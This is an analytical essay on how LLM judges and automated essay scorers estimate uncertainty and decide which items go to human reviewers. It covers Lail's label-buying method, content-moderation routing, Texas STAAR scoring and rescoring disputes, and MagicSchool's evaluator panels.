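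None of the three studies used several independent human labels per item, so they cannot show how often a second check was wasted on a question that divides people. SCOPE came closest, since it used MT-Bench, which has several votes for some of its pairs. But Badshah and colleagues compared each verdict with a single preferred answer, and they left out pairs that a person had judged equally good. The retrieval study used reference answers and no human raters.

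Li and colleagues had people recheck some of the benchmark labels. One team member judged 183 items, most of which JEV or GPT-6 had apparently got wrong, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 judged them too, and one of the paper's authors decided the 39 items on which the two differed. Of 69 JudgeBench pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 had disagreed, the final decision favoured GPT-6 on 57, JEV on one and neither on the other 11.

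Of the 15 JudgeBench pairs that both judges had apparently got wrong, ten had no clear winner, and in six of those both answers were acceptable. Sending these six to GPT-6 cost money, and its choices were still counted as errors. Only one or two people decided each item, so the study doesn't show whether a larger group would have split over these pairs or agreed that both answers were acceptable.

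## Telling a judge's ignorance from the experts' disagreement

An LLM judge may predict an even split because the experts disagree or because it cannot predict what they think, and buying more labels helps only in the second case. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes a way to estimate each kind of uncertainty using the judge's predictions and the human labels its operator already has. Lail works for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI applications.

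### What entropy adds together

An operator with a limited budget for expert labels might request them for the items whose predicted vote shares have the highest entropy. Suppose a grader predicts with certainty that half the pool prefers answer A in one pair. In another pair, it gives a 50% chance that everyone prefers A and a 50% chance that everyone prefers B. The next rater has a predicted 50% chance of choosing A in both pairs, so the entropy is 0.69 nats for each. The operator would rank the pairs equally, even though one label would show which answer everyone prefers in the second pair and no number of labels would reduce the disagreement in the first.

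The entropy of a prediction is the sum of these two kinds of uncertainty. If $p$ is the true vote distribution, $m$ is the average of all the distributions that the grader considers possible, and $y$ is the next label, then

$$
H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I(y; p) .
$$

The first term is the average entropy of the possible distributions, which measures the disagreement expected to remain even if the true shares were known. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much information one more label is expected to give about those shares. The first pair has 0.69 of disagreement and no ignorance, and the second has the reverse.

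Researchers don't all measure ignorance this way. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that a case like the second pair has the most ignorance possible under one common definition, because the two remaining possibilities contradict each other. Under another definition, it has almost none, because only two remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that the measure should depend on the decision being made. The first definition is the useful one for buying labels, since a label on that pair is worth a great deal.

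### Counting the judge's prediction as labels

Lail's model counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels, called the trust. Suppose the judge predicts shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three labels, and the trust is 5. The prediction then counts as 3, 1.5 and 0.5 labels. If four experts have voted 2, 1 and 1, adding their votes gives 5, 2.5 and 1.5.

These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible set of vote shares. The proportions of the counts give the average shares, here 56%, 28% and 17%. The total, here 9, is the amount of evidence, and a larger total means the true shares are probably closer to the average. Simple formulas for this distribution give both parts of the entropy without querying the judge again.

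The table compares this item with one that has the same shares and ten times the evidence, and with one that has no human labels yet and a prediction of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03:

| Item | Counts | Total entropy | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, little evidence | 5, 2.5, 1.5 | 0.981 | 0.880 | 0.101 |
| Split, much evidence | 50, 25, 15 | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.011 |
| One-sided, no human labels | 4.5, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.386 | 0.275 | 0.111 |

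The first two items tie for first when ranked by entropy, and the third comes last. Ranking by ignorance instead puts the third item first and the second last, because the grader can already predict almost exactly how the experts split on the second.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives what looks like the opposite advice, which is to assign more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion. Lail's formula for the value of one more label shows when this is right. If $\alpha_0$ is the total evidence, the label's expected reduction in squared error is

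$$
\Delta = \frac{1 - \sum_j m_j^2}{(\alpha_0 + 1)^2} .
$$

The numerator is 0.59 for the split items and 0.18 for the one-sided one, so with equal evidence a label is worth about three times as much on a split item. But the value falls with the square of the evidence, so a label on the second item is worth only 1/83 as much as one on the first. The best division of a labeling budget would give the split items only about 1.8 times as much evidence as the one-sided ones.

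The operator can estimate the trust from existing labels. Suppose the judge predicts 60% for a label on many items with ten human votes each. Across these items, the number of votes for that label would have a standard deviation of 1.5 if the predictions were exact, and 2.4 if the trust were 5. Lail's method chooses the trust that best fits the observed spread, and lets it vary with features of the item, such as how closely the text resembles items that people have already labelled. Items with one vote each can't be used to estimate the trust, because the chance that a single vote matches is 60% whatever the trust. An operator with one label per item would first have to collect more labels for some of the items.

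### Dice with known biases

Lail checked the estimates against 500 three-sided dice with known biases. Each roll stood for one expert's label. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die, which could be detailed or uninformative, and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The method then added between zero and ten actual rolls.

The true disagreement was the entropy of the die, and the true error was the distance between its actual probabilities and the updated prediction. Each estimate tracked its own target and had little relation to the other one. The table shows the rank correlations:

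| Estimate | With true disagreement | With true error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

With more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true average of 0.892.

This is a cleaner separation than researchers usually get. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers in which the rank correlation between estimates of the two uncertainties was 0.8 to 0.999, so the estimates were measuring nearly the same thing. But Lail's method had a large advantage, because it used labels showing which of four levels of detail each description had. An operator grading essays has no such label for how much relevant information the judge has. Total entropy also correlated with the error at 0.57, not far below 0.66, because this judge predicted an even split whenever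 it had no information.

The judge's stated confidence was useless for finding errors. Error here is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, from 0 to 2:

| Description of the die | Judge's error | Stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 (the paper gives both) | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

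With no information, the judge probably assumed the die was fair and was confident about that. Its confidence fell almost to zero when it was told only that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about as accurate as before. When the judge had nearly complete information, its confidence was 14.8, which is far too low for predictions that were almost perfect, though Lail describes it as calibrated. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.

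Lail also let the judge revise its own predictions after seeing the rolls. Lail concludes that the formula did better, but the judge's average error was slightly lower, at 0.258 compared with 0.262. Without the level of detail, the formula's error was 0.307. The judge could update its predictions just as well by itself, so the case for the formula is that it estimates ignorance.

### Choosing which ChaosNLI items to label

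ChaosNLI, with a hundred human labels per item, allowed a test on real disagreement. Lail used half of each item's labels for fitting and for purchases, and the other half to measure error. Each of the 3,113 items started with between zero and ten visible labels. Several rules then chose a tenth of the items, 311, to receive more. The table shows how much error those labels removed in total, on the same scale as for the dice:

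| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| Highest value of one more label ($\Delta$) | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest entropy after adding the labels | 6.9 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, but ranking by entropy was no better than choosing at random. The improvement was about 0.02 per chosen item, compared with an average judge error of 0.458. Counting each item's existing labels worked about as well as the full model, with a difference of 0.7 (95% interval, −6.3 to 7.1).

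The evidence is weaker still because the result for mutual information came from an exploratory comparison of seven rules. Lail had planned to test the $\Delta$ rule, whose advantage over entropy was inconclusive (4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4). The mutual information result also held, with a larger gap, when a fifth of the items received labels, but not clearly with smaller budgets.

The simple rule tied because nearly all the variation in evidence came from the label counts. The number of visible labels ranged from zero to ten, while trust was nearly the same on every item, at about five labels and mostly between four and six. Lail created the variation in label counts by hiding labels. In a dataset where every item has three labels, ranking by ignorance and ranking by entropy would give similar orders unless trust varied, and the simple rule could not distinguish between items.

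Five labels may be a slightly high estimate for this judge. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the combined votes of 32 models were as close to the human shares as 2.3 human labels on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and 3.75 on the SNLI part. They counted each model's single answer rather than asking it to predict the shares, so their figures aren't directly comparable to the five-label estimate.

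Lail's simulations suggest that the full model could help where a judge knows some subjects much better than others. With 2,000 artificial items and widely varying trust, ranking by entropy fell 81 percentage points short of the best possible choice, and random choice fell 85 points short. Ranking by the estimated value of a label stayed close to the best, and the fewest-labels rule performed better than entropy but worse than estimated value. But Lail generated these items from the same model the method assumes, so good results were likely.

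In a second simulation, that assumption did not hold. When the judge's stated confidence was backwards, the method learned to treat high confidence as a warning and kept an advantage of about 50 points over entropy. When the confidence contained no information and the quality of the predictions varied, the advantage fell to 3.6 points. Adding a moderately good signal of familiarity from a source other than the judge raised it to 23.5 points. A test on real data would need items that vary in how well the judge knows them and have dozens of human labels each. Lail found no public dataset with both.

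### Ignorance that more of the same labels won't reduce

Labels for an item reduce a judge's ignorance about that item, but not necessarily about others. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved this with an artificial example in which every training label is a fair coin flip that reveals nothing about the case of interest. A single label from that case removes the uncertainty about it, which no number of training labels can do.

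Similarly, a few labelled eighteenth-century letters could improve the politeness grader's scoring of such letters more than another thousand workplace emails like those it was trained on. So an operator needs to know which labels would help, as well as how ignorant the grader is. Lail's trust estimate has the same weakness, since it is based on items that people have labelled and may be wrong for a kind of item that nobody has labelled yet.

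Young also showed that the usual measure of ignorance, how much several trained versions of a model differ, can fail badly. In one experiment, the true ignorance stayed at 0.368 while the measure fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight versions had learned the same compromise prediction. An operator relying on that measure would have wrongly concluded that the grader had nothing left to learn.

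### Learning when to send moderation decisions to a person

An operator can also train a second model to predict when the judge will be wrong, without separating the two uncertainties. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company Zefr, did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their judge could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The second model, a linear one, combined the judge's answer probabilities, its stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" flags into a score for how likely the judge was to be correct. Items that scored below a threshold went to a human reviewer.

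On OpenAI's set of 1,680 moderation texts, the learned score detected errors better than the answer probabilities alone. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its AUROC was 0.93, against 0.84 for the best simple measure. With GPT-4o, the two were almost equal at 0.91 and 0.90. Results were mixed on 1,500 videos in twelve languages, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Each video test set contained only 45 errors, so these figures are uncertain.

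Bachar and colleagues report that moderating the texts with GPT-4o mini cost 38 dollars with the learned rule, compared with 127 with no reviews and 132 with the best simple rule. Their formula overstates the savings. It adds the cost of reviews to the cost of the errors that get through, then subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches. Caught errors are already left out of the total, so subtracting them counts the same saving twice.

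The published scores imply that the learned rule caught about 105 of the 150 errors with 148 reviews, and that the simple rule caught about 117 with 331. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Counting in units of one error, and assuming that reviewers are always right, the totals are

$$
45 + 0.64 \times 148 \approx 140 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 33 + 0.64 \times 331 \approx 245,
$$

compared with 150 for trusting every verdict. The learned rule was far better than the simple one, but it saved about 7% compared with no reviews at all, not 70%. With reviews this expensive, Chow's rule would send an item to a person only when the judge was more than 64% likely to be wrong. The threshold that Bachar and colleagues chose was usually near 50%.

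The two flags are this system's closest match to Lail's distinction, but the terms are nearly reversed. Bachar and colleagues call missing evidence aleatoric and a gap in the policy epistemic. Under Lail's definitions, a missing transcript is a source of ignorance, because someone could supply it. A gap in the policy can make careful reviewers disagree, and more labels would not change that, although a clearer policy might.

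They suggest sending items with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to revise the guidelines. Both seem sensible, but the experiments didn't check whether the judge chose the correct flag. The experiments showed only that removing the flags raised costs, most clearly with two Gemini models. The learned score also predicts agreement with a single correct answer for each item, so a low score could mean that the item is beyond the judge's ability or that reviewers would disagree about it.

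### Buying labels and publishing a verdict

The decision to buy another label is separate from the decision to publish a single rating. For the split item with counts of 50, 25 and 15, ignorance is only 0.011, so another label is not worth buying. But 44% of the pool would choose something other than the leading label, so a grader that has to predict one unknown expert's rating should withhold its prediction or report the shares instead.

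A grader that predicts the majority label can publish its rating, because under the Dirichlet model the leading label has a more than 99% chance of being the most common one. For the item with counts of 5, 2.5 and 1.5, that chance is only about 80%, so it is worth buying a few more labels before abstaining.

Lail proposes a separate score for withholding, the expected squared error in the estimated shares. It is 0.059 for the item with little evidence and 0.006 for the one with more. This score suits an operator who publishes the shares, but one who publishes a single label per item could not use it alone, because the item with more evidence would pass however divided the experts were.

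*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes a related distinction between rejecting an item because its label is ambiguous and rejecting it because the classifier saw little or no similar training data. A lack of similar training data is a reason to collect labels for similar items. An ambiguous label may still be a reason to involve a person, but for a different task. For example, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends having people review the texts on which several language models disagree, in order to find ambiguities in the instructions.

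## Low-confidence essay scores sent to human readers in Texas

Bachar and colleagues trained a second model to predict when an automated moderator would be wrong. Texas has used the same idea in its school exams since December 2023. A scoring engine from Cambium Assessment gives each written answer in English a first score, and a second model estimates whether a human reader would give the same score. The answers with the least certain scores go to human readers.

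The exams are the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that a 2023 redesign had multiplied the number of written answers by six or seven. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023. With the scoring engine, it expected to need fewer than 2,000 and to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

*Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, from the Texas Education Agency, gives the fullest account of the system. It covers 9,690,388 responses to the reading and writing tests of April 2024. Two thirds were short answers worth one or two points. The rest were essays, which two readers each score from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The readers' scores are added, so an essay can earn up to 10 points.

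People scored 28.2% of the responses, for one of three reasons:

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Unusual response | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The random check measures the engine's performance and supplies new training data. A response counts as unusual if, for example, it contains many words that did not appear in the engine's training data, or if the engine's two essay models give scores more than one point apart. Expert readers score the unusual responses. Human readers never see the engine's score, and their score replaces it whatever the reason for the review.

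The final version of the engine flagged about 65,000 responses for unfamiliar words, and experts gave nearly all of them zero. Reviewing these was probably a waste of the experts' time, and the agency is considering leaving such responses to the engine. Essays flagged for odd scores were a better use of their time, because the experts gave them marks across the whole scale.

The engine gives an automatic zero, without sending the essay to a human reader, to essays that are blank, have fewer than nine words, are mostly in Spanish, or copy at least 80% of their text from the exam. In spring 2024, 10% of essays received these automatic zeros, including 16% of those in third grade. The agency removes these essays before it draws the random sample, so its agreement figures don't show whether human readers would also have given them zero.

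### From two essay models to one confidence score

The engine has two models for each essay trait, one trained on the first reader's scores and one on the second's. This keeps the readers' disagreements in the training data, as training a grader on separate raters' labels does. But the "first reader" is whoever read a given essay first, so neither model learns a particular person's scoring habits.

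The engine combines the two models by working out the probability of each possible total. For a total of 3 on ideas, this is

$$
P(3) = P_1(0)P_2(3) + P_1(1)P_2(2) + P_1(2)P_2(1) + P_1(3)P_2(0) .
$$

Suppose the first model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0 to the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second assigns 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The probability of a total of 3 is 0.01 + 0.30 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.43. The next most likely total is 4, at 0.29, so the engine reports a 3. For short answers, both models learn from the final human score, and a logistic regression combines their outputs.

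The confidence model is a probit regression. It predicts whether the engine's score will match the final human score:

$$
P(\text{match}) = \Phi(b_0 + b_1 z_1 + \dots + b_k z_k) .
$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_k$ describe the pattern of the scoring models' outputs, and $\Phi$ turns the weighted sum into a probability using the normal distribution. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 1 gives 84%. Cambium fits the weights on held-out responses, coding each one as 1 if the scores matched and 0 if they didn't.

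The engine gives each essay one confidence value for ideas and one for conventions, standardizes both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds them. The sum is no longer a probability, and a high value can offset a low one. For example, an essay with +1.5 for ideas and −1.5 for conventions has a total of 0, the average, so it would not go to a human reader even though its conventions score is doubtful.

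A low confidence value, like a low score in Bachar and colleagues' system, can reflect the engine's limits or disagreement among readers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), low-confidence responses often lie on the border between two scores.

### A threshold that sets the workload

The agency sends a response to a human reader if the engine's confidence in its score is below the 10th percentile for that question. About a tenth of responses therefore go to readers whether the engine scores that question almost perfectly or poorly, so the rule doesn't limit how many errors the engine can make on the rest.

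In spring 2024, the engine matched the final human score on 95% of the low-confidence answers to a ninth-grade task that involved rewriting sentences. On a fourth-grade reading question, it matched on only 72% of the random sample, and leaving out the low-confidence answers would raise that to about 76%. So people rescored ninth-grade answers that the engine nearly always got right, while the engine alone scored most answers to the fourth-grade question, where it differed from the human score about a quarter of the time.

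A single threshold on the estimated probability of a match would have sent far more of the fourth-grade answers to human readers and few of the ninth-grade ones. This is the simple form of Chow's rule, which assumes that the reviewer's score is correct. Two readers agreed on only 68% of the fourth-grade answers, so many reviews would have replaced one debatable score with another. The ninth-grade reviews are harder to justify, because two readers agreed with each other no more often than the engine agreed with them.

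The threshold also helps Texas meet its goal of having people score at least 25% of responses. The Texas Education Agency is considering a change that would send fewer responses to people because of low confidence. If the agency makes the change, it may raise the percentile threshold or enlarge the random sample to keep meeting that goal.

Cambium used two successive versions of the engine. It trained the first on answers from earlier years. Shortly after the April tests closed, it retrained the engine on part of that month's random sample and rescored everything. A response went to a human reader if either version scored it with low confidence. If each version had flagged a tenth of responses, the total would have been between 10% with complete overlap and 20% with none. The actual figure was 16.4% of all responses, but that leaves out the ones already removed for other reasons. Among the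 remaining short answers, it was about 19%, so the two versions must have rarely flagged the same answers, or else each flagged more than a tenth.

The versions sometimes appear to have flagged more than a tenth of responses. Low-confidence routing reached 21% on one sixth-grade short question and 24% on the seventh-grade essay, which would be impossible if each version flagged only a tenth. The percentiles came from held-out responses, and live responses may have been harder. The agency notes that the retraining data consisted mainly of responses on which two readers had agreed. Some held-out sets were also small. The tenth-grade essay's set had 376 responses, so the lowest tenth was about 38 essays.

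Another drawback of using both versions is that human readers replaced some scores that only the outdated version had flagged as low-confidence. The agency proposes to ignore that version's flags.

### Agreement on the low-confidence responses

If the confidence model works, the engine should match readers less often on flagged responses. Readers should also match one another less often on those responses if people find them hard to score. The table shows average exact agreement across questions. For short answers, it compares the engine with the final human score. For each essay trait, it compares one of the engine's two models with the first reader and the other with the second.

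| | Random sample: two readers | Random sample: engine and human | Low confidence: two readers | Low confidence: engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 1 point | 93.9% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Short answers, 2 points | 75.8% | 78.5% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
| Essay traits, first model | 66.5% | 66.5% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Essay traits, second model | 66.5% | 70.6% | 54.9% | 55.2% |

On short answers overall, the engine agreed with human readers 15 percentage points less often on the low-confidence responses than on the random sample, while readers agreed with each other only 6 points less often. The confidence model therefore flagged many answers that were harder for the engine than for people, which are worth sending to a reader.

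On essays, by contrast, agreement between readers fell by 12 points, and the two models' agreement with readers fell by 14 and 15 points. (The agency's text gives 19 for the second model, but its table gives 15.) The readers thus shared most of the engine's difficulty with these essays. On 11 of the 16 combinations of essay and trait, the second model matched a reader at least as often as another reader did.

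Sending essays to human readers had a clearer benefit in a few cases. Readers agreed with each other on 60% of the ideas scores for low-confidence sixth-grade essays, while the two models matched them on 50% and 49%. On tenth-grade conventions, readers agreed on 48% of the scores, and the models matched them on 41% and 42%.

The agency concluded that the routing worked adequately because the engine did badly on the responses it flagged. That test is too easy for essays, because a confidence model that flagged only essays on which readers disagree would also pass, even though a second opinion would do little to settle their scores. The better test is whether the engine does worse on the flagged essays than another reader would.

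### What a human score adds

On the low-confidence short answers, a reader's score matched another human score about 6.5 percentage points more often than the engine's did. Over a million such answers, that is roughly 70,000 extra matches, or one for every fifteen answers that people read. The true gain may be a little larger, because the engine was compared with the final score, which an expert had settled in some cases and which is probably easier to match than a single reader's score.

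Most of these answers had only one reader, whose score may have differed from the one most readers would give. The agency assigns a second reader to a quarter of short answers and calls in an expert if the two disagree.

Low-confidence essays always get two readers, and an expert if their scores on a trait are more than one point apart. Adding two scores makes the total more stable than either. The fair comparison for the engine's total is therefore a second pair of readers, which the agency didn't have. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, gives an estimate. If single readers' scores have a correlation of $r$, the totals from two pairs should have a correlation of about

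$$
\frac{2r}{1+r} .
$$

The agency reports quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones and can stand in for the correlation here. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On low-confidence essays, kappa between single readers averaged 0.53 for ideas and 0.41 for conventions, so a second pair's totals should agree with the first pair's at about 0.69 and 0.58. The engine's totals agreed with the first pair's at 0.66 and 0.54. By this estimate, a second pair would have matched the first only slightly better than the engine did.

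Human scores did more to remove consistent errors on particular questions. On low-confidence ninth-grade essays, the engine's conventions score averaged 1.83 out of 4, compared with 2.27 from readers. On one third-grade short question, the engine's scores were too high, averaging 1.34 out of 2 compared with 1.15 from readers. First and second readers' averages were almost identical throughout. Consistent errors matter because Texas uses the results to grade schools from A to F, and such errors don't cancel out across a school's students the way chance disagreements between readers tend to.

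### The rescoring requests

Parents and school districts can ask to have a person rescore a test. Rescoring cannot lower the score, and the agency charges $50 if the score stays the same.

In 2024 the Dallas school district requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers, and about 43% gained points. In 2025 it sent 5,420 tests and 35% improved, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). If the district paid the fee for every test that didn't improve, the 2025 reviews cost about $176,000. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 rescored tests went up, and seven students who had failed English passed. One of the seven could stay on the basketball team's schedule instead of taking a remedial class.

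Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, saw two years of such results as a pattern that harmed trust. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, where scores rose on 37% of 79 tests, objected that the state rates schools as if scores were exact. The agency replied that human readers vary too, that people had originally given some of the scores that changed, and that districts usually submit tests whose scores they expect to rise.

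By late July 2025, Texas districts and parents had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring, and 28% of the submitted tests had received a different score. The agency stressed that the changed tests were a small share of all tests, but that share was 0.2% largely because people submitted only 0.7% of tests. Nobody rescored the rest, so the number that would have risen is unknown. The 28% rate can't be applied to them, because districts chose which tests to submit and had to pay when they wrongly expected a higher score.

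Many scores would rise under a rule that keeps only increases, even without that selection. On the random sample of essays from 2024, the engine and the readers gave different totals for ideas 46% of the time, with nearly the same average, so the readers' total must have been higher on roughly 23% of essays. If Texas had rescored essays at random and ignored every decrease, about that many would have gained points on ideas alone. A rise in 28% of selected tests is therefore not evidence that the engine is unusually inaccurate or harsh. In the random sample, its average score for ideas was higher than the readers' on seven of the eight essays.

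The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted across the state. In Dallas, they rose on 85% of roughly 450 tests, and in nearly 40% of cases the increase was at least four points out of ten. Borderline disagreements rarely produce a change that large. In 2024, the engine and the readers differed by more than one point on only about 7% of third-grade essays for each trait.

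Districts may have picked out the most glaring cases for rescoring. Automatic zeros may also be a cause, because they were most common in third grade in 2024 and a reader who rejected one could add many points at once. A scoring report for 2025 or 2026 like the one for 2024 might help settle this, but the agency does not appear to have published one. It could also publish the rescoring results separately for automatic zeros, other engine scores and human scores.

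Some educators also worried that the engine would penalize students who write informally or mix in Spanish words. The results from the random sample are somewhat reassuring. On two-point short answers, the engine matched the human score on 78.4% of responses from students still learning English and 78.1% of those from White students. On essays, it matched more often for the English learners. But these figures exclude the automatic zeros, and they can't reveal a bias that the engine shares with human readers.

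### What the court said rescoring can prove

Five districts sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing that year's school ratings, and 28 more joined them. They argued in part that the new scoring system had caused low scores on the reading test (The Texas Tribune, 2024). A trial court blocked the ratings. In July 2025 the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the case in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

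The districts' witnesses were school administrators, who described results they couldn't explain and pointed to the scores that had gone up after rescoring. The state called experts from the committee that advises it on testing. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, testified that the engine does better than another human reader would and attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. The districts offered no expert testimony, and the court held that without it their doubts were not evidence that the scores were unreliable.

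The court reasoned that a score change after rescoring shows that the engine and a reader disagreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right.'" This is correct for a single essay, especially a borderline one.

Rescoring a large random sample of essays can show whether the engine is too harsh by human readers' standard, even if nobody knows the right score for any essay. It would be too harsh if readers gave higher scores than the engine far more often than lower ones. The districts' results couldn't show this, because the districts chose which tests to rescore and the agency had ruled out lowering scores. The state's evidence for the engine is also agreement with human readers, but it is stronger because much of it comes from random samples. Ho's claim fits the overall results for 2024, but on low-confidence short answers the engine did worse than a second reader.

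The court had to decide whether the education commissioner had exceeded his legal powers, not whether the engine is accurate. State law has an expert committee judge a test's validity and doesn't specify whether people or machines should score the test. One judge dissented in part and would have let the districts gather more evidence before the case was dismissed.

### Rescoring essays near a boundary

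In 2025, Texas lawmakers considered banning AI scoring of written answers but instead passed *H.B. No. 8*, which replaces STAAR from the 2027–28 school year. The law also requires automatic rescoring of essays by people when a student is one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The agency introduced this rule two years early, starting with the December 2025 tests.

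This rule selects essays by whether a scoring error could change the student's performance level, instead of by the engine's confidence. A one-point error can keep a student from passing if the total is just below the boundary, but does not change the performance level if the total is far from it. The rule resembles the earlier one of escalating a summary only when its plausible ratings include both passing and failing ones. It also spares families the $50 gamble, which the principal of the Dallas high school thought few parents there would take.

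The rule gives a second reading only to students just below the boundary, so the state corrects errors that kept students from passing but not errors that let them pass. Even if readers and the engine were equally accurate, some students would move up by chance and the share passing would rise. Reviewing essays on both sides of the boundary would avoid this, though some students would then lose a pass.

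The new rule should also produce better evidence about the engine, because nobody selects these essays on the suspicion that their scores are too low. The Texas Education Agency (2026) promised districts a report comparing the original and new scores for December 2025. If the report includes decreases as well as increases, it could show whether the engine is too harsh near the boundaries. It would still lack results from students just above the boundaries.

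A separate correction in September 2026 raised the A–F ratings of nine schools and five districts. The Texas Tribune reported that the correction concerned typed answers of a number, a word or a phrase, which the engine had not scored.

The replacement test will drop the short answers, where low confidence was most useful for finding the engine's mistakes. It will keep the essays but score them out of 6 instead of 10, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Spring 2026 House Bill 8 Assessment Updates* (2026). Only blank or nonsense essays will get zero, so an essay that copies heavily from the exam may no longer get zero automatically. Because the score scales will change, Cambium or any other supplier would have to refit the confidence model and set a new threshold.

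## Reporting a failure rate when some outputs get no verdict

Texas has to give every essay a score, but many operators of automated graders only want an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that fail a safety standard. MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, monitors its products with 21 evaluators. Each is an LLM judge that looks for one kind of failure, such as ignoring a student's distress, giving away an answer or breaking off mid-sentence. It passes or fails a response after the response has been given, and analysts read the failures, called flags, to decide whether to change the product.

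*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the failures flagged during six months of monitoring were false alarms. The factual accuracy evaluator's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day when a vendor upgraded the model behind it, although the products had not got worse. A second judge then re-examined all 140,000 flagged failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The failure rate across 2.5 million evaluations was 5.6% by the first judge's count and 0.3% if both judges had to agree.

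### Flagging a response only when every run fails it

MagicSchool made three changes. First, it gave 16 of the evaluators a panel, in which one model reads the same response with the same instructions three to five times. The panel stops at the first pass, so it flags a response only if every run fails it. The other five evaluators still use a single run. Second, MagicSchool chose the judge model separately for each evaluator. Third, it softened most of the rubrics so that doubtful or isolated problems pass. For example, the old sycophancy rubric could fail a response for three phrases of lavish praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and they must visibly crowd out the teaching.

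The team tested the evaluators on 2,482 artificial requests that were likely to cause trouble, each answered by Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Share of flags that were right (precision) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False alarms fell by 99%. The evaluators also caught all 570 severe failures the team had planted in a separate set, whereas eight of the evaluators had previously missed some. The exact figures are probably too favorable, because the team chose its settings using the same 2,482 responses. The team also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. A panel can only remove flags, so the 19 extra confirmed failures must come from the new models and rubrics or from the different checks.

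Repeating the run contributed less than the other changes. When the team changed only the panel size for three evaluators, going from one run to three cut flags by about 40%. If a judge wrongly flagged a random 2% of responses on each run, all three runs would agree on only 0.0008% of responses. But the runs share a model and a rubric, so an error in applying the rubric on one run will probably recur on the others. The reading-level evaluator went from flagging 11% of responses to none with a single run, so its whole improvement came from the new model and rubric.

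Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same gap between consistency and accuracy in a study of 21 judges. Some repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but still strongly favoured answers in a particular position. A panel of different models would share fewer errors, but MagicSchool decided that mixed panels were too complicated to run. Combining models also has limited benefit, since the 32 that Li, Yu and Li combined were worth fewer than four human labels.

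### What the planted failures leave untested

The team kept a planted failure only if people found it unambiguous and, for most evaluators, only if several LLM judges agreed. Catching all of these is weak evidence of catching less obvious failures. If a single run would fail a moderately bad response 80% of the time, five runs would all fail it with probability $0.8^5 = 0.33$, so a panel that requires a unanimous verdict could catch every severe case and still miss two thirds of the moderate ones. Some of the planted sets were also small, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

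A split panel is a kind of abstention, since the judge hasn't reached a verdict. MagicSchool records these cases as passes and logs them outside the main queue. The log is incomplete because a response that passes on the first run never gets a second run.

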